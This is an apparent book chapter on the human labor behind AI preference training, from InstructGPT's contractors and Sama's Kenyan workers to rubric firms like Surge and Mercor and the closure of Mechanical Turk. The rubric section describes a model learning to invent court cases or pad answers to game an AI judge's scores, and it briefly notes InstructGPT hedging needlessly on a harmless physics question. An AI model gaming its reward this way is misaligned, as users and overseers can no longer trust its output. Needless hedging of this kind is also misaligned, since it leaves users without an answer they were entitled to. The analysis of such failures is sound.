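For InstructGPT, OpenAI expanded from one task to almost any prompt a customer might type. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. A screening test measured how well applicants recognized and handled sensitive prompts, and how often they agreed with the researchers. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to another 33,000. Each ranking produced six to 36 pairs, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

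Labelers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarizing a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, so human feedback was a far cheaper way to improve the model for OpenAI's customers than making it bigger.

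Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, followed a month later with a similar assistant. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the training improved the model's results on almost all the language tests they used. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, crowdworkers compared pairs of replies in two separate collections. In one, they chose the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmless one. Bai and colleagues updated their models with new comparisons about once a week, a schedule that requires a steady supply of labelers.

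*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method that trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In its tests on summaries and short dialogues, the method did as well as RLHF or better. It needs less computing and engineering, but people still have to make the comparisons.

### How often people agreed

Two people who choose at random agree half the time when there are two options, and a quarter of the time when there are four. The last column of the table corrects for this, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement).

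| Study | Who judged | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful stories | Two labelers | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Two labelers | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Two researchers | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labelers | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
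| Stiennon and colleagues | A labeler and a researcher | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two screened labelers | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two unscreened labelers | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |

The screened InstructGPT team agreed about as well as CrowdFlower's workers had on personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, though the studies used different texts and are only roughly comparable. Stiennon's researchers agreed with each other only slightly better, so careless workers cannot be the main cause of the disagreement. When those researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%. Either discussion resolves most of the difficulty or people give way to their colleagues.

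The table shows no evidence that InstructGPT's screening test raised agreement among labelers. The unscreened labelers, whom OpenAI hired only to evaluate the finished models, agreed with each other more often than the screened ones did. The unscreened group may have had easier pairs to judge. The test was also meant to find people who would notice harmful content.

CrowdFlower's customers had usually combined several workers' votes, but OpenAI mostly paid for one judgment per comparison. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority vote of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler, but they chose to spend the money on more comparisons. Leaving out the less reliable workers did not improve their reward model.

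### Whose preferences the models learned

Stiennon and colleagues said openly that they defined a good summary by their own judgment and hired labelers because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. High agreement with the researchers showed that the labelers had learned to apply that judgment. Of the 21 labelers who answered a survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

The labelers hired by Ouyang and colleagues were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled unclear cases. Most of the prompts came from customers, many of whom had joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged partly because they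 had told labelers to reward humility.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) claimed only to have shown that its method could fit a model to one particular group's preferences, not that this was the right group. The researchers argued that no model could suit everyone at once. They suggested building models that different communities could adjust, and giving more weight to labelers from a minority when a text affects that minority. They had kept the labeling team small so that they could talk to its members.

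OpenAI's researchers also tested whether other people shared the labelers' preferences. Reward models trained on the choices of four-fifths of the labelers predicted the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers in the training set. The unscreened labelers also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened ones did. But all the labelers came through the same two suppliers, so the results do not extend far beyond the kind of person who takes such work.

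### Who supplied the workers

The three OpenAI papers on language models all name Scale AI as a supplier. Two also name Upwork, and one names Lionbridge. None names Figure Eight or Appen as a source of labelers. Either company may still have sold preference data to someone, especially since OpenAI does not disclose its outsourcing partners, according to Perrigo (2023) in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. But CrowdFlower is connected to RLHF through its methods and labor model, not through any documented supply of data.

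The connection in methods is fairly direct. Stiennon and colleagues traced their reward model to earlier work on ranking search results, the problem for which Biewald had first bought crowd judgments, and Van Pelt had already polled people on which page designs they preferred. In both periods, companies bought small judgments through outside suppliers from people they did not employ. But the working relationship could be much closer in the later period, and Stiennon and colleagues thanked 36 contractors by name.

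### Sama's work for OpenAI

Perrigo's investigation, published by TIME in January 2023, concerned a separate OpenAI project. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, the former Samasource, whose workers in Kenya labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a classifier that could catch such text before it reached ChatGPT's users, and to help clean its training data. CrowdFlower's Wikipedia labels had been used for the same kind of supervised learning. Sama's workers sorted passages into categories rather than choosing between a chatbot's answers, so their labels were not preference data.

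About three dozen people worked in three teams, one for each subject. Perrigo reviewed payslips and internal documents and interviewed four of the workers, who asked to remain anonymous. Sama and its workers disagreed about the conditions:

| | Workers and documents, as reported by TIME | Sama's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay after tax | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250, according to three workers | 70 |
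| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers could get only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Workers had two to four minutes for each passage by their own figures, and nearly eight by Sama's. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered buildings, benefits and supervisors. The lowest-paid workers earned less than the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi.

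All four workers told Perrigo the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child, and called the experience "torture". OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to the filter and called the work a necessary step in reducing harmful content. It said it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and counseling, and that it had understood workers could refuse tasks without penalty.

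Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. It attributed the decision to a second project, in which OpenAI had asked it to collect sexual and violent images and then sent instructions that included illegal categories. Sama delivered 1,400 images, and a billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such material and had not opened the files, and it blamed a miscommunication. The four workers said managers had told them the contracts ended because of a TIME report that month on Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

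The three text contracts were worth about $200,000 according to the documents, or about $150,000 according to OpenAI, which did not pay the full amount because they ended early. Most of the workers moved to other projects and no longer received the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, which had been on top of a basic salary of $170. Others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers, who said they wanted to spare staff from such material, that staff relied on the work to provide for their families.

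## Expert data firms and the decline of the open crowd, 2023–2026

Anyone who could read could say which of two summaries was better, but by 2025 AI laboratories also wanted people to judge whether a legal memo relied on the right law or a treatment plan was safe. Few people in an open crowd could do this, so the laboratories bought the work from firms that recruit lawyers, doctors, programmers and other professionals. Between 2023 and 2026, Appen shrank, and Mechanical Turk and Sama closed.

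### Turning a lawyer's judgment into a number

Professionals write example answers for supervised learning, as InstructGPT's labelers did. Laboratories also pay them to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers to a request, usually with points for each criterion.

Suppose a California company asks whether it can stop a departing engineer from joining a competitor. A lawyer writes four criteria, and the model being trained produces two answers:

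| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that California voids almost all employee non-compete clauses | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that the company can still protect its trade secrets | +3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the exception for people who sell their share of a business | +2 | No | Yes |
| Cites a court case that does not exist | −4 | Yes | No |
| Reward (total divided by 10) | | 0.4 | 0.7 |

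A second AI model, called the judge, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. The training software adds up the points and divides by 10, the most an answer can earn. Reinforcement learning then uses these numbers, instead of a reward model's scores, to make answers like B more likely.

If the judge doesn't notice that the case is invented, A scores 0.8 and beats B, so the model learns to invent cases. The weights also matter, because with a penalty of only one point, A would tie with B even if the judge made no mistakes.

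If the lawyer had only chosen B, the laboratory would not have learned why. The rubric records the lawyer's reasons, and the judge can use it to score thousands of practice answers without more help. But qualities that the lawyer did not list have no effect on the score. Three of the four criteria reward including something, so a model can also raise its score by padding its answers with every point that might be on the list.

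### How well rubrics and AI judges work

For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. To test GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model that judged responses against these criteria, they compared its decisions on some of the criteria with those of physicians. It scored about 0.71 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and did better than the average physician in five of seven subject areas. That makes it a reasonable substitute for one physician, but this is a modest standard because physicians often disagreed with each other.

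*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI, used rubrics to train models. These models scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than models trained with a judge that gave each answer one overall mark. HealthBench also uses rubrics for grading, which may favor models trained this way, and Scale sells rubrics to laboratories.

In that study, a language model wrote most of the rubrics from a good reference answer. Rubrics it wrote without one were less useful. Expert knowledge therefore still mattered, but a laboratory may be able to get much of it from one good answer instead of paying for a rubric written by hand.

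### AI feedback and automatic checks

AI feedback replaces some human comparisons. *Constitutional AI*, an Anthropic paper, describes a two-stage method. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, the model generates two answers to each request. Another model uses a principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer, to estimate how likely each answer is to be better. These estimates become preference data for a reward model, and the rest of the training works like RLHF.

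Anthropic used 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by a model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people. People also wrote the principles and 42,496 of the harmful requests. The method therefore replaced a large part of the crowd's work, including much of the unpleasant work.

*RLAIF* (2023), by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, compared AI and human feedback for training models to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those from a model trained only on written examples 71% of the time. The figure for a model trained on human feedback was 73%, a difference small enough to be chance. Summaries are an easy case, though, because an AI model that does not know the law cannot provide a lawyer's knowledge when it compares legal answers. The model's biases also affect every comparison it makes.

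Some tasks don't require a judge because software can check the model's work. In mathematics, it can compare the model's final answer with the known one, and in programming, it can run the model's code against tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained its R1-Zero model this way, rewarding it for correct answers in a required format and using no human demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on a US mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

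These checks resemble gold questions, except that they test the model instead of the worker, and they have the same weaknesses. Code can pass every test and still fail on an untested case, and a correct final answer can rest on faulty reasoning.

Developers can extend automatic checks to office work by building simulated tasks. For example, a programmer might copy an accounting system, fill it with invented customers, and have the model refund one of them. Software then inspects the records and gives a reward of 1 if the right customer received the right amount and the model changed nothing else, or 0 otherwise. An accountant can help design the task and decide what counts as success, but nobody has to grade each attempt.

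### Scale AI and Surge AI

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, valuing the company at about $29 billion, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Some customers reportedly stopped working with Scale the same month, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave because Meta might learn about Google's research through Scale. Scale said that its business remained strong and that it would protect customers' data as an independent company.

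Surge AI had already overtaken Scale by then. Edwin Chen, a former Google and Meta engineer, founded Surge in 2020 and funded its growth from its own income. In July 2025 SiliconANGLE (2025) put its annual revenue at more than $1 billion, compared with about $870 million for Scale in 2024. Palazzolo and Weinberg, in *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*, noted that Surge overtook Scale without any investors.

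Surge has more than a million labelers and experts and has helped train Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research service. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives Surge's 2025 revenue as $1.4 billion and Chen's stake as 75%. The revenue figure fits the earlier one, but Surge is private and does not publish accounts.

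| | Surge AI | Scale AI | Mercor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2020 | 2016 | 2023 |
| Revenue | About $1.4 billion in 2025 | About $870 million in 2024 | $614 million in the first half of 2026 |
| Valuation | $15 billion to $30 billion in reports of possible funding | About $29 billion, June 2025 | $20 billion, November 2026 |
| Outside investors | None reported | Meta owns 49% | Venture capital firms, Nvidia, Salesforce and others |

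### Mercor's growth and its dependence on laboratories

Mercor began in San Francisco as a recruiting service, then used its recruiting software to find professionals for AI laboratories. Reports of its growth mix different measures of revenue, but they mostly agree once those measures are separated.

The best figures for Mercor's revenue come from financial documents obtained by The Information, a technology news site. Gross revenue, which includes the money Mercor passes on to contractors, was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. That implies about $361 million for 2025. The Information reported gross revenue of just $10 million for 2024. The 70% cannot be growth over the first half of 2025, as some later accounts describe it, because Mercor's revenue was running at only $100 million a year in March 2025 and about $450 million a year that September.

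Brendan Foody, Mercor's co-chief executive, also said that annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). If this is June's revenue multiplied by twelve, Mercor took in about $167 million that month and an average of $89 million a month over the previous five. The two figures are compatible, but Mercor would take in $2 billion over a year only if monthly revenue stayed at June's exceptionally high level.

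About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build large general-purpose models. Mercor has told investors that its biggest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Losing a large customer is a risk for Mercor, as it was for Appen, which had depended on five technology companies for a similar share of its revenue.

In March 2026, attackers breached Mercor through an outside supplier's software, and Meta suspended its work with the company. Meta had not resumed the work by late July, according to a Chinese summary of The Information's report (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). A breach is especially serious for a firm like Mercor because its tasks and rubrics can reveal what a laboratory is trying to improve.

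Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. 茄子 reports that Mercor expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. To reach those margins, Mercor would have to pay contractors a smaller share of revenue or sell more products that need less of their time.

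In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a New York startup that had spent two years copying hundreds of business applications for use in simulated tasks. Mercor also wants more customers outside the AI laboratories. For each business customer, it builds a test based on the company's own work and uses the results to decide how to train a model further. Companies building large models now supply 91% of Mercor's revenue. It forecasts that their share will fall below a third by 2030, but it prepared these projections to attract investors. According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, it is also seeking Chinese model developers as customers.

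In November 2026 Mercor announced a $750 million funding round at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. An undisclosed part of the money went to employees selling their shares. The announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), mentions more than five million experts "in our network getting paid". Two-thirds of Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year is about $410 million, or $82 for each of five million people. Most of them must have done little or no paid work, as with the crowd of a million that Biewald once counted.

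### Appen after Google

Appen's revenue fell from $447 million in 2021 to $273 million in 2023. The company blamed weak demand for digital advertising and lower spending by its main customers. In January 2024 Google, its largest customer, told Appen that it would end their contract by 19 March. The contract had brought in $82.8 million in 2023, or 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said the decision was part of an effort to make its work with suppliers more efficient, and Appen said it had received no warning.

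Appen's revenue fell again in 2024, to about $234 million. The company was selling data for language models by then, but not enough to replace the Google contract. The newer firms may have taken some of its business, though neither Appen nor Google gave that as a reason.

Appen continued to offer Figure Eight's software as its AI Data Annotation Platform (ADAP), which still used CrowdFlower's quizzes and gold questions. Customers could use it to compare chatbot answers as well as label images.

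### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers in July 2026 and announced in August that the site would close on 30 September. In its notice, Amazon said only that the decision followed an "assessment". A spokesperson told CNBC that Amazon remained focused on giving customers the best possible experience, but did not explain the closure.

Krista Pawloski had worked on Mechanical Turk since 2008 and helped organize its workers. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), she said Amazon had put fewer resources into the site while rivals arrived, and that many workers had moved to those rivals. Some people still worked there almost full time, and insurance and travel companies that used it had 35 days to find a replacement.

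The Next Web also suggests that AI had become able to do the kind of work the site sold, and cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of workers used AI to do their tasks, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West of EPFL in Switzerland. They asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarize 16 extracts from medical research papers. To identify text from a language model, they trained a classifier and recorded keystrokes, which showed whether workers had typed or pasted their answers.

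They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. With only 44 people, the estimate could be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction by chance alone, and the classifier could also be wrong. Summarizing a short text is one of the tasks for which ChatGPT is most useful, so the result is weak evidence about people drawing boxes around cars. It also does not show why Amazon closed the site three years later.

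CrowdFlower's methods could not solve the problem of workers using chatbots. A worker who pastes in a chatbot's correct answers passes the quiz, earns a high trust score and gets more work. Gold questions test whether an answer is right, but a customer buying human preferences also needs the answer to come from a person.

Andrew Lauzon, who rated answers for Google's Gemini through the contractor GlobalLogic, said that managers told raters to ask Gemini about unfamiliar topics instead of spending an hour researching them.

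### The end of Sama

Sama gave notice to 1,108 employees in Nairobi on 16 April 2026, after Meta ended a contract that had supported much of its work there. According to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), Sama had tried to keep the work and said it was supporting the affected employees. Its country head, Annepeace Alwala, said changes in clients' programs were normal in the industry.

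By November, Sama was selling off its assets. The company blamed lawsuits in a letter to creditors seen by Perrigo (2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Former Facebook moderators in Kenya had been suing Sama and Meta since 2022. Judging by the timing, the loss of Meta's contract seven months earlier probably left Sama with less money for legal costs.

### Pay and security

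Professionals can earn far more than Mechanical Turk's workers did. Mercor said in October 2025 that its experts made more than $85 an hour on average, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes a few who earn over ten times that. Many others in the United States earn about as much as shop assistants.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by the union AWU-CWA and the labor advocacy group TechEquity, covers this lower-paid group. It draws on a survey of 160 US workers, conducted from April to July 2025, and longer interviews with 15. Survey respondents worked for 28 suppliers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

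| | Share of workers | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employees | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employees | 36% | $21.00 |
| Independent contractors | 19% | $20.50 |

The median of $15 an hour leaves out unpaid time. About two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight unpaid averages $11.76 an hour. The 2017 estimate of $2 an hour on Mechanical Turk included time spent looking for tasks, so comparing $2 with $15 overstates the improvement.

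Time limits can reduce pay further. A Telus worker described being paid for five minutes when checking a video took ten. On Outlier, Scale's site for contractors, a former worker had two hours to make a model produce a bad answer and was not paid if it didn't. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, workers in five countries said that Outlier mostly did not pay for training and meetings.

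Work can also stop without warning. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31% of workers had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. A former Outlier worker was suspended for three months, with no formal way to appeal, until a manager stepped in. The worker suspected that automated software had flagged the account by mistake. CrowdFlower had also shut out workers automatically, but only from tasks that paid a few cents each.

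These percentages may overstate the problems. The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then recruited participants through social media and workers' networks. People with complaints were probably more likely to respond. Only 21 independent contractors reported their pay. Many participants also liked working from home on their own schedule, and some had disabilities that ruled out other jobs.

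People with advanced degrees did not always get expert work. A biologist with a PhD told the researchers that people with and without doctorates did the same work on every task but one. A former Outlier worker with a business background had an answer marked down by someone who knew less about the subject. When the worker appealed, managers advised doing more tasks to raise the average.

Some professionals take the work because they have lost other jobs. Futurism, citing interviews by The Wall Street Journal, describes Peter Valdes-Dapena, an automotive journalist who was laid off in 2024 and now critiques AI-written news articles for Mercor. He reasoned that AI would continue whether or not he took part. In the 2025 survey, 52% of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed it would replace their own.

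In September 2025, GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI. Google told Wired that the workers were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those companies were responsible for their working conditions. Google also said it checked its suppliers against a code of conduct. OpenAI had given much the same answer about Sama's workers in Kenya.
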